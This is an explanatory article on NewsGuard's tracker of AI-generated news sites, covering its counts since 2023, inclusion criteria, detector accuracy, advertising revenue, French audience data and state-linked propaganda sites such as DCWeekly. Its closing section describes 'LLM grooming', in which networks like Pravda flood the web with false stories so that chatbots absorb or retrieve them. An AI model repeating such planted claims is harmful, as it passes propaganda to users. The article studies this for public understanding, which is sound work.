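# NewsGuard's tracker of AI-generated news sites

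## What is the tracker, and what has it counted since 2023?

The AI Tracking Center is a public web page where NewsGuard, a New York company that rates news outlets, keeps a running count of websites that look like news but publish a substantial part of their text from AI without telling readers. NewsGuard now calls such a site an AI content farm. Older coverage calls it an Unreliable AI-Generated News site, or UAIN, the name NewsGuard (2023) introduced in May of that year. The first count, in April 2023, found 49 sites. The page, titled *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* and written by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gave a total of 3,749 sites in 16 languages on 23 June 2026. It also includes a selection of NewsGuard's reports, but anyone who wants the full list of domains has to ask the company for it.

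### NewsGuard and its customers

Steven Brill, a journalist and media entrepreneur, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, founded NewsGuard in March 2018. Its staff score news sites from 0 to 100 on journalistic practices such as correcting errors and disclosing ownership. NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores under 60. Readers can subscribe to a browser extension that shows the scores, but the company mainly licenses its ratings and data to other businesses. Advertisers and their agencies buy lists of sites to avoid and sites to favour. Search and social media platforms license the ratings to show to their users.

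AI companies also became customers. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article critical of NewsGuard, reports that the company began offering them the same data in machine-readable form in February 2023. NewsGuard has since built its own news chatbot. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbot draws only on about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's journalists have rated as generally reliable.

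The tracker is part of this business. NewsGuard (2026) reported 3,006 sites on 12 March 2026 in a press release for a new product, a data feed that steers advertisers away from AI content farms. NewsGuard's partner was Pangram Labs, which makes software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. NewsGuard therefore has a commercial reason to present the problem as large and growing. It also has some reason to keep the list accurate, since advertisers who pay to avoid fake outlets would not want to lose ad space on real ones.

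### How a content farm makes money

A content farm is a website or group of websites that publishes many cheap articles to sell the advertising space around them. The business is older than AI chatbots and depends on programmatic advertising, in which automated auctions decide where ads appear.

A site's owner typically pastes code from an advertising company, such as Google's AdSense service, into the site's pages. When a reader clicks on a headline in a search result or social media feed, the page loads and the code puts its empty ad slots up for auction. Software acting for advertisers bids on the slots, the winning ads fill them, and the owner gets a share of the price. The bidders mainly want to reach the reader, whom they may know from earlier browsing, and care much less about the page. *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) describes ads that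 in effect follow people around the web, with several intermediaries between the brand and the site. A brand's ads can therefore appear on a site that nobody at the brand has seen. Advertisers can give their buyers a list of sites to exclude, but the list covers only sites that somebody has already found.

The owner's profit is the advertising income minus the cost of the articles, and cheap AI text lowers that cost. When the tracking center opened in June 2023, NewsGuard (2023) quoted Brill comparing the new sites to the Macedonian content farms of a few years earlier, but saying that the new ones "cost even less to produce". O’Connor (2024), in *Watch Out*, mentions that a NewsGuard analyst set up an AI content farm for $100. Brewster and colleagues counted about 8,600 articles on World-Today-News.com in one week of June 2023, or some 1,200 a day, compared with around 150 a day at *The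 New York Times*. When an additional article costs almost nothing, it can pay for itself with only a handful of readers.

O'Connor argues that this especially harms local newspapers, because the farms compete for the same advertising money without having to pay for a newsroom. The argument is plausible, though she gives no figure for the loss.

Some operators now buy sites that already have an audience. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates Brown Brothers Media, which buys legitimate news sites and turns them into content farms with AI text and fake writers. The brothers who run it claim 50 million page views a month.

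### The first 49 sites

NewsGuard published its first count, *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023), on 1 May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. It identified 49 sites in seven languages (Chinese, Czech, English, French, Portuguese, Tagalog and Thai) that appeared to be mostly or entirely written by language models. Sadeghi and Arvanitis found the sites by searching for phrases that chatbots produce when they refuse or fail to complete a request, and all 49 had published at least one. A headline on CountyLocalNews.com, a site about crime and current events, included the words "Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt".

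The sites had bland names, such as Biz Breaking News and Daily Business Post, and covered politics, health, entertainment, finance and technology. Some published hundreds of articles a day. The sites rewrote much of their material from real outlets, and BestBudgetUSA.com seemed mainly to summarise CNN. Bylines, where there were any, often read "Admin" or "Editor", and one site illustrated its author profiles with photographs of other people. ScoopEarth.com, which ran formulaic celebrity biographies, had 124,000 Facebook followers, while FilthyLucre.com had none on any of its three social media accounts.

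Sadeghi and Arvanitis wrote to the 29 sites that listed contact details. Two confirmed that they had used AI, two replied without answering the questions, and 17 did not respond. The other eight addresses did not work. After publication, someone from ScoopEarth wrote in to insist that people wrote all its articles.

A few of the sites published serious falsehoods. In April 2023, CelebritiesDeaths.com ran an article headlined "Biden dead. Harris acting President, address 9am ET". The article broke off with a chatbot's apology that it could not complete the request. But Sadeghi and Arvanitis wrote that most of the sites did not spread misinformation. The sites typically published dull, derivative text surrounded by advertising.

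Press coverage of the later totals often dropped that qualification. George Washington University's *Websites Containing AI-Generated Fake Articles Increased Over 1,000% Since May* (2023) quotes *The Washington Post* on the growth of "websites hosting AI-created false articles" from 49 to more than 600. The Guardian Nigeria's *Concerns as AI fake news websites rise to 713 in February* presents all 713 as sites that use AI to spread fake news. Both totals count sites by how they produce their text and whether they disclose it, so a site that only used AI to reword accurate CNN stories, without saying so, would qualify.

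### The count from 2023 to 2026

Most of the dated totals below come from NewsGuard's publications. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* adds one for 2024. The only total for 2025 comes from the reference list of *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite. The list gives the tracker's title at the time, but no month. The monthly rates are simple averages between one exactly dated total and the next.

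| Date | Sites | Languages | New sites per month since the last exact date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 49 | 7 | – | Sadeghi and Arvanitis |
| 19 May 2023 | 125 | 10 | about 130 | NewsGuard |
| 8 June 2023 | 150 | 12 | about 40 | NewsGuard |
| 26 June 2023 | 217 | – | about 110 | Brewster and colleagues |
| 19 December 2023 | over 600 | – | about 65 | George Washington University |
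| 22 February 2024 | 713 | 15 | about 50 | The Guardian Nigeria |
| 2024, month unknown | 966 | 16 | – | The Decoder |
| 11 November 2024 | 1,121 | – | about 45 | O’Connor |
| 2025, month unknown | 2,089 | – | – | *Synthetic Sources?* |
| 12 March 2026 | 3,006 | – | about 120 | NewsGuard |
| 23 June 2026 | 3,749 | 16 | about 220 | Sadeghi and colleagues |

The total has risen at every count, quickly in the first weeks, when analysts had just started looking, then by around 50 sites a month through most of 2024, and then much faster again. Sites are counted when analysts find them, so a site may be much older than its entry on the list. BestBudgetUSA.com, one of the original 49, dates from May 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

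In March 2026 NewsGuard said that the number of sites had more than doubled over the past year, to 3,006, and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. The total must therefore have been below 1,503 a year earlier, and it had already passed 1,121 in November 2024. This means the list grew by an average of between 125 and 160 sites a month over the year, so the rate of 300 to 500 can be correct only if it was recent.

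The next published total also shows slower growth than NewsGuard announced. The count rose by 743 in the 103 days between 12 March and 23 June 2026, or about 220 a month. At the low end of NewsGuard's range, it would have passed 4,000. The count was still growing more than four times as fast as in 2024, but it had sped up less than NewsGuard suggested.

The gap has several possible explanations, and NewsGuard's published figures are not enough to determine which is right. When NewsGuard first used the automated detector from Pangram Labs, it may have found a backlog of older sites, leaving only newer ones to find later. NewsGuard's analysts check the detector's results by hand, so their available time may limit how many sites they can add. Operators may also have launched fewer sites or become better at hiding them.

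The public page may also lag behind the company's database. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, said in the March announcement that the company was identifying sites "often at a rate of dozens per day", but a copy of the tracker that Sadeghi and colleagues updated five days later still showed 3,006 sites. If NewsGuard revises the total in batches, the June figure may already have been out of date when it appeared.

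A shortage of sites seems the least likely reason. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports a separate count of more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, about four times NewsGuard's total for all 16 languages. The two counts may well define a site differently, but a gap that size suggests NewsGuard could still add many more.

### Who pays for the sites

In the best-known finding about how these sites make money, Brewster and colleagues reported on 26 June 2023 that 141 major brands had advertised on them that May and June. NewsGuard analysts in the United States, Germany, France and Italy visited sites on the list during those months, using different browsers, private browsing mode and software that made them appear to be in other countries. They took screenshots of the ads they saw and kept only those for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.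 This left 393 ads on 55 of the 217 sites then on the list. All the ads appeared beside articles that contained a chatbot's error message.

Google's ad service delivered 356 of the ads, just over 90%. The report does not name the companies behind the other 37. Google's rules barred its ads from pages with "spammy automatically-generated content". When NewsGuard asked about this, Google asked for more detail but had not replied further by the day before publication. One AI-written article on a food site had 15 Google ad slots.

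The brands included banks, department stores, broadband providers and sportswear companies. Brewster and colleagues did not name them, saying the companies probably did not know where their ads were running. They wrote to 40 of the companies, and the four that replied declined to comment. Most of the ads ran on low-quality sites that did not spread misinformation. An exception was MedicalOutline.com, which offered natural ways to prevent cancer and carried ads for a bank and a vitamin shop, among others.

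This was a small, unusual sample. The ads depend on who is browsing, so other visitors would have seen other brands, and the analysts recorded only large companies and only pages with an obvious error on them. Marketing Brew's *Ads for blue-chip brands are being served on ‘unreliable’ AI-generated sites* (2023) quotes NewsGuard's general manager as saying that the report "almost certainly understates the scale of this problem". That is probably true of the number of brands, but this number is a poor guide to the amount of money, since a single ad impression was enough to put a company among the 141. Google's share is also hard to interpret without knowing its share of ads on comparable sites, as it runs the largest service of this kind. NewsGuard repeated the figure in March 2026 without its date, when it was nearly three years out of date.

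Nobody seems to have estimated how much advertisers spend on the AI sites themselves. MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* notes that NewsGuard's report gave no dollar amount. It also cites an estimate from the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, that large advertisers were spending $13 billion a year on "made-for-advertising" sites of every kind. NewsGuard and the measurement company Comscore had earlier estimated that $2.6 billion a year went to news sites that publish misinformation. Both categories cover far more than AI content farms.

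In October 2025, an AI content farm called "News 24" published an article claiming that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, if the Puerto Rican rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. But the story combined a famous brand, a famous performer and a quarrel, which attracts clicks. Readers who opened it saw ads for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube, Priceline, Hotels.com, Skechers and GoDaddy. These companies therefore helped to fund a false story, very probably without knowing it.

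This time NewsGuard named the brands, but it did not say how many people read the article, which companies placed the ads or what the site earned. Google may both profit from such pages and send readers to them. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* says that AI content farms appear in Google News and in Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles on phones, and often carry AdSense ads. Advertisers that license NewsGuard's new data feed can have their software skip listed sites before bidding through buying platforms such as The Trade Desk, but the feed does not screen out sites that NewsGuard has not yet found.

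## How does a site get on the list, and what does the total measure?

A site joins the list when NewsGuard's analysts find it and decide it meets the company's criteria. NewsGuard has changed how it finds sites since 2023, and apparently its criteria too, so totals from different years do not measure quite the same thing.

### Searching for chatbot phrases

In April 2023, the analysts ran their first searches on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring platform for phrases such as "as an AI language model" and "my cutoff date in September 2021". These phrases appear on a website when someone publishes a chatbot's output without reading it. When they found a site this way, the analysts looked for similar phrases in its other articles and pasted some of those articles into GPTZero, an AI text detector. Sadeghi and Arvanitis give the example of a report about G7 finance ministers on WaveFunction.info.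 It read like ordinary news, but GPTZero rated it "likely to be written entirely by AI".

A phrase like "I cannot complete this prompt" was strong evidence against a site, since no journalist would write it in a news story. But the analysts found all 49 of the first sites by searching for such phrases, so they would have missed any site whose operator deleted them before publishing.

Bloomberg reviewed the 49 sites independently, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Have Been Used to Create Dozens of News Content Farms* (2023) reports that none of them disclosed using chatbots. Only two operators admitted using AI, and their replies were vague. The owner of Famadillo.com described an experiment in editing old articles with AI, and the founder of GetIntoKnowledge.com wrote of "automation at some points" under human supervision. NewsGuard could not see how the sites worked internally, so it had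 to judge them by what they published.

### The criteria of 2023 and 2026

NewsGuard published four criteria on 19 May 2023, and a site had to meet all of them. The March 2026 announcement lists only three.

| | May 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | Clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content | AI produces a substantial portion of the content, according to Pangram's detector |
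| Human oversight | Strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight | Not listed |
| Presentation | An average reader could assume that people wrote the content | An average reader would assume that people wrote the content |
| Disclosure | The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content | The same |

NewsGuard also changed its search method. Under the system it announced in March 2026, Pangram's software flags whole sites that seem to contain a lot of AI text, and analysts review the flagged sites and remove false positives.

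It is unclear whether NewsGuard has dropped the criterion on human oversight. The tracker page, which Sadeghi and colleagues updated in June 2026, still lists all four criteria and describes this one as "equally important", since a news site that uses AI with effective oversight does not count as a content farm. A detector cannot make that distinction because it estimates only whether AI wrote a text. An AI-written article may get the same score whether or not an editor has checked its facts. The analysts may still look for signs of oversight in their review, but the March announcement does not mention this.

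Totals from before and after the change are hard to compare. If the analysts no longer require evidence of missing oversight, the category has become wider. If they still do, they can now find careful operators whom the phrase searches missed. Either change would raise the total even if nobody had launched a new site, so some of the faster growth since 2024 is probably due to the new method. NewsGuard has not published a breakdown showing how much.

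The total also seems cumulative. The tracker page gives the number of sites identified "to date" and does not mention removing sites that have since closed.

### Newspapers and bought-up news sites

The criterion on oversight matters most for real newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the AI detector Pangram to check about 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled about 5% of them as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 193 did not disclose any use of AI. In its announcement, NewsGuard contrasts content farms with the "many legitimate news outlets" that disclose their use of AI, but such disclosure seems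 to be rare.

Most of these newspapers would stay off the list anyway, because AI wrote only a small part of what they published. But AI use was very uneven. Pangram flagged more than 15% of the articles from Boone Newsmedia, a newspaper chain, including about two thirds of those on science and technology. NewsGuard does not define "a substantial portion", so it is unclear whether this would be enough to put a newspaper on the list. Under the 2023 criteria, a newspaper like this could have cited its editors as a reason to be left off.

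Editors do not always catch the errors. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human-written, and found false or invented claims in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. One supposed newspaper in the sample, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles attributed to invented reporters, and would presumably count as a content farm under either set of criteria.

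Brown Brothers Media, which buys established news sites and fills them with AI text, easily fits most of the criteria. Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across its sites. Tangermann (2026) reports in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that one of the sites, *Space Daily*, published articles under the name of a nonexistent engineer, which would certainly lead readers to assume that a person wrote them.

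The oversight criterion is again the difficult one. AV Club's *Read This* summary of the investigation mentions that the company also used writers in Southeast Asia, so people did some of the work, though perhaps not the checking. A site with a long history also has an archive of genuine journalism, so a detector's result could depend on which articles it samples. Without the full list, outsiders cannot check whether NewsGuard has counted these sites.

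Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after the investigation appeared. If the total is cumulative, it would still include any of the company's sites that NewsGuard had already listed.

Whether a site discloses its use of AI can also be a matter of judgement. Acrimed's *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, published in November 2026, quotes the legal notice of a French local news site, which states that a computer program writes the articles and that nobody reviews them before publication. The notice is unusually explicit, but few readers open legal notices, so an analyst could reasonably decide that the site does not "clearly" disclose its use of AI.

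### How often the detector is wrong

A detector gives each text a score and labels it as AI if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (human texts labelled as AI) but increases false negatives (AI texts labelled as human).

Independent tests of Pangram have found that it rarely flags human writing as AI or misses AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four AI models write equivalents. On news, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of the human texts and missed at most 0.33% of the AI texts from any one model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% and missed up to 1.7%. These figures somewhat overstate both detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold at the value that worked best on the same texts.

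The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages and caught all 297 AI passages that came from a simple prompt. But it missed 10% of the passages in which models imitated an author's style from five samples, a method that a site operator could also use to avoid detection.

Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022 (ChatGPT was released on November 30). Two of the researchers work for Pangram, but the result is close to what Jabarian and Imas found.

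The detector is less reliable on text written partly by a person and partly by AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. Russell and colleagues compared two detectors on 1,000 news articles and found that GPTZero agreed with 98% of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78% of its "AI" verdicts, probably because the two programs treat mixed text differently. NewsGuard does not explain in its announcement how it counts mixed articles.

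All these tests concern single texts, but NewsGuard has to judge a whole site. Checking many articles should help, since a few random mistakes would not change the overall result. It would not help if the detector kept making the same mistake, for example because a site's human writers all follow the same rigid template.

Even a small error rate can produce many wrong flags when most sites are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software checks 50,000 news sites, of which 2,000 are content farms. If it catches 95% of the farms and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine sites, it flags 1,900 farms and 480 genuine sites. About a fifth of the flagged sites would then be genuine, and advertisers using the unchecked list would stop buying space on them. With a false positive rate of 0.08%, the software would wrongly flag only about 38 sites, or 2% of all flags. Pangram's own *Technical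 Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) makes the same argument about a competitor with a false positive rate of 9%.

NewsGuard's analysts can remove such mistakes, and they can check things that a text detector ignores, such as whether the named reporters exist. They may also be good at recognising AI text themselves. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect it accurately. But reviewing the flagged sites won't find the 100 farms in this example that the software missed.

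### A larger count in France

Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, has built a much longer list without using a detector. He told Jordaan that detectors produce too many false positives and false negatives. The tests above suggest that false positives are no longer a good reason to avoid Pangram.

Manach looks mainly at who runs a site and how it publishes. He checks whether the authors exist and how many articles each one publishes a day. He looks up the publisher in the site's legal notice and in domain registration records, and searches for other sites that use the same advertising ID. Finding one site can therefore lead him to dozens more. Fewer than 300 operators launched over three quarters of the sites he has found, and about 100 of them run networks of more than 20 sites.

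Manach's list grew from about 75 sites in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025. It had reached 4,000 by July 2025, according to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). A year later it had 15,000 in French alone. He has also found about 1,500 sites in English.

The two counts differ partly because Manach includes sites that AI writes "wholly or partly", while NewsGuard requires a substantial portion. Many of his sites also belong to link farms, which exist to raise other websites in search rankings and hardly need readers. Manach keeps his full list secret as well, because operators often move to new addresses once someone exposes them. Such moves could inflate any cumulative count, since the same business would appear twice.

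### From sites to readers

NewsGuard's total counts a site with four million readers the same as a site with none. The best evidence on readership comes from France, where Manach worked with the audience measurement company Médiamétrie and GESTE, an association of online publishers. Médiamétrie automatically records the browsing of a panel of nearly 20,000 people, which it used to estimate the audience of 251 of Manach's sites (GESTE, *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l’IA*, 2025). All of them had appeared among the 1,000 sites that Google Discover recommended most.

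In October 2025 these sites had 15.7 million visitors, or about a quarter of the French population. But the visits were short. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, give these figures for an average day that month:

| | AI-generated sites | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,732,000 | 17,252,000 |
| Time per visitor | 1 min 15 s | 11 min 14 s |
| Pages per visitor | 3 | 10 |
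| Time per page | 25 s | 1 min 8 s |

Multiplying visitors by time gives about 36,000 hours a day that the French spent on the AI-generated sites, about 1% of the 3.2 million hours they spent on news sites. The audience was very concentrated, with 87% of the AI-generated sites drawing fewer than 250,000 visitors a month and the largest drawing 4.4 million. The thousands of sites that Médiamétrie left out would probably add only a little to the total, since they had not made it into Discover's top 1,000.

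The audience has since grown. GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) reports 23 million monthly visitors in April 2026, which is nearly 40% of the French by its own account and about 36% using the first study's population base. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because the second covers a different set of 232 sites, including some that Microsoft's MSN portal recommended. GESTE also reports 3.5 million visitors, which appears to be a daily figure and would be double the number in October. If each visitor still spent 75 seconds, and time on news sites had not changed, the share would have risen to a little over 2%.

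These numbers are relevant to a wider argument about AI and misinformation. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a larger supply of misinformation need not mean that people see more of it. Exposure would rise only if people wanted more misinformation than they could already find, and the internet already has plenty of false stories that almost nobody reads. Most people consume very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users, often strong partisans, consume most of it. Attention is also limited, so making false stories easier to produce does not make it easier to get anyone to look at them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people predicted.

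The French data partly support this. Thousands of AI-generated sites together accounted for a tiny fraction of the time people spent on news, and most had small audiences. On an average day, 84% of their visitors also went to a regular news site, so these sites had not generally replaced other news.

But the data also point to a weakness in Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that exposure is low mainly because demand is low. Few people seem to have looked for these sites, but when a recommendation feed chooses the articles, more supply can lead to more exposure without any rise in demand. In the first study, 77% of visits came directly after a visit to Google, and Manach told Jordaan that AI-generated sites made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025. The increase in exposure depends largely on how well Google filters its recommendations.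 A Google spokesman told Waugh that the company keeps the "vast majority" of low-quality, mass-produced content out of Discover, but the rest still reached a quarter of the country.

The French study also measures visits to AI-generated sites, not exposure to false stories, which could be much lower. France is a wealthy democracy with a competitive press, and Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from countries like this and that AI could do more harm elsewhere.

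## What have the sites published, and how have states used them?

Most AI content farms mainly reword other outlets' news, but some have also published false stories. Some of these stories are unchecked language model errors. Operators invent others to attract clicks, and governments use some sites for propaganda. Readers often cannot tell the cause from the article alone, and a story written for money can later serve as propaganda.

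### Errors and hoaxes

Sites that publish AI text unedited can run false stories, because language models sometimes invent facts. On Christmas Eve 2023, the American local news app NewsBreak used AI to report a murder in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that never took place, according to the media critic Kennedy in *Reuters exposes NewsBreak’s Chinese ties and AI-based local news hallucinations*. It is unclear whether NewsGuard lists NewsBreak.

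Models can also present old events as new, which Sadeghi and colleagues described as a recurring problem when the tracker listed 794 sites. WaveFunction.info's article about G7 finance ministers is probably an example. In April 2023 the site welcomed an agreement on "prompt fiscal support" against the economic effects of the coronavirus outbreak, which sounds like news from early 2020. At the time, ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so a model asked for G7 news could easily have produced an old story.

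In a CelebritiesDeaths.com article claiming that Biden was dead, the chatbot's apology cited OpenAI's policy against generating misleading content. Sadeghi and Arvanitis took this as a sign that the site's operators had asked for a false story, and the operators of a site about dead celebrities have an obvious reason to want one. But a program that automatically feeds rumours from social media into a chatbot could produce the same page without anyone intending a hoax.

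Similarly, the apology in CountyLocalNews.com's headline appeared because the chatbot had refused a request about "vaccine genocide", which it called a conspiracy without scientific support. NewsGuard's early phrase searches were therefore good at finding refused requests for hoaxes, but not hoaxes that a model had written as asked.

An AI content farm named CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. According to NewsGuard, Russian state media amplified the claim, and large US social media accounts then picked it up. NewsGuard does not name the accounts, say how many people saw their posts, or identify who runs CitizenWatchReport. The site's motive could have been advertising money, as with the Coca-Cola hoax, or hostility to American aid for Ukraine.

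The story was useful to Russian state media whatever the motive behind it, because American readers have less reason to distrust a claim from an apparently American website than one from Russian state media. The case also shows a limit of audience figures, which count visits to a site but not the people who see its claims repeated on social media.

### How a fake newspaper spreads a planted story

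Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads false stories partly through websites made to look like local newspapers. The operators of these sites fill them with ordinary news and publish an invented story among the real ones. Social media accounts and other outlets then repeat the invented story, with the fake newspaper as its apparent source. Researchers call this narrative laundering, because each repetition makes it harder to see where the story came from.

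Fake local newspapers are older than AI chatbots, and many are American, so a fake local paper is not in itself evidence of Russian involvement. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Interlochen Public Radio (2026) that these "pink slime" sites existed before 2016 but are now very easy to set up. Metric Media, one of the largest networks, created an estimated 1,200 supposedly local sites and used them to promote right-wing candidates and the interests of corporate clients.

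The best-documented Russian-linked example is DCWeekly.org, which posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site had helped launder over a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The most successful claimed that President Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress, which was debating aid to Ukraine at the time.

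The yacht story and others like it were carefully constructed, and Wack and colleagues think the site's AI-written articles mainly served as a backdrop for them. In this way they differed from the hoaxes on commercial sites. AI made the fake newspaper look busy and professional, but it was not needed to write the lies that spread.

Several kinds of evidence tie DCWeekly to Russia. The site copied much of its material from the Russian state broadcaster RT and later used AI to translate and rewrite articles from Russian state outlets. The wider network spread pro-Kremlin stories through social media and through outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. Some articles also contained notes that the AI model had accidentally included, revealing part of its instructions. According to one note, the article was critical of American support for the war in Ukraine and cynical about NATO and the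 US government.

Copying from RT is weak evidence by itself, because DCWeekly copied just as freely from The Gateway Pundit, an American right-wing site. The notes are stronger evidence because they show that the operators asked for this slant.

John Mark Dougan, a former US marine, is the person most often linked to the fake local papers. He fled to Russia while facing charges of extortion and wiretapping in Florida. The Daily Tribune (2024), a Philippine newspaper, identified him as the owner of a network of dozens of sites that imitated independent local news. In August 2024 these sites claimed that the Democratic Party was behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump that July. As evidence, they cited a supposed recording of a private conversation involving Barack Obama.

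### How many of the sites are state-linked

NewsGuard originally counted such sites separately. In 2024 it reported 167 Russian-linked sites posing as local media but left them out of the tracker's main total. It also excluded a Chinese government website described by Sadeghi and colleagues, which cited AI-generated text as its authority for a false claim that an American laboratory in Kazakhstan was infecting camels to endanger people in China.

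By March 2026, the main total included state-linked sites. NewsGuard attributed 358 of the 3,006 sites on the list, or about 12%, to Storm-1516. The share of state-linked sites may be higher, since NewsGuard says its data also cover sites tied to China and Iran but gives no number for them.

The change makes the list's growth look somewhat larger than it was. The total rose by 1,885 between November 2024 and March 2026. If none of the 358 sites was on the list in November 2024, they account for 19% of that increase. NewsGuard may have known about some of them since 2024 and counted them elsewhere.

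The number of Russian-linked sites appears to have grown roughly in step with the rest. Adding the 167 Russian-linked sites to the November 2024 total of 1,121 gives them a share of 13%, about the same as in 2026, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same operations.

### What changed when DCWeekly adopted AI

DCWeekly was already publishing when it began using AI, so researchers can compare its articles from before and after the change. Wack and colleagues downloaded almost every article on the site before the BBC's report made the operation public. They analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

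Until September 20, the site copied articles word for word, usually replacing only the name of the original outlet. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles other outlets had published the same day. One article from the first day included a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

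The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted AI. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before adoption, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the drop as their baseline to avoid overstating the increase.

AI raised output probably because the operators had been short of suitable articles. Copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it, but only a few highly partisan sites published stories with the slant the operators wanted. A model could add that slant to an ordinary story from a mainstream outlet. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help decide which ones to use. It gave 75 points to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the American tax authority.

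Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure does not really support this. They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics (28 in this case) and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of these shares for every article:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and the value rises as the article mixes more topics more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper calls it "almost twice".

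However, this measures the variety within each article, not across the site. A newspaper with 28 articles, each about a single, different topic, would average 0 despite covering 28 topics. Better evidence for a wider range is that the site started to draw on Fox News and several Russian state outlets, which cover more subjects than its earlier sources.

The subjects certainly changed. Wack and colleagues used a second model to score how strongly articles from June and October 2023 matched certain descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

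| Subject | June, before AI | October, after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The increases for guns and crime remained when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, though Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could explain some of the overall shift. The researchers could not tell whether the operators had wanted these subjects or the shift was a side effect of the new system.

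Wack and colleagues tested the articles' persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants who had read one were asked how much they agreed with its main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible in both periods.

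So the site published much more without an obvious loss of quality. This does not mean that AI made its propaganda more persuasive. The experiment used only ten articles per period, all on one subject, and could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. Participants also read the articles because researchers asked them to, while the site had to attract readers.

The study is still the best available test of what AI changes, because it follows a real operation rather than a laboratory imitation. Its main weakness is that it covers only one site, whose operators may have hired more people or changed their plans when they adopted AI. GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so the persuasion result may no longer hold. The paper also reports that the operation quickly created several very similar sites after the BBC exposed DCWeekly. This suggests that losing one site did it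 little harm, which may matter more than output per site.

### Do such sites now target chatbots?

A propaganda site can spread its claims with few visitors if chatbots repeat them. Chatbots learn from text on the web during training, and many also search the web before answering. Filling the web with false stories in the hope that chatbots will repeat them is called LLM grooming.

The main suspected case of state use is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network collects content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing its own. Its sites mostly republish and translate, so it is unclear whether they would qualify as AI content farms. Flooding the web in this way does not require AI-written articles.

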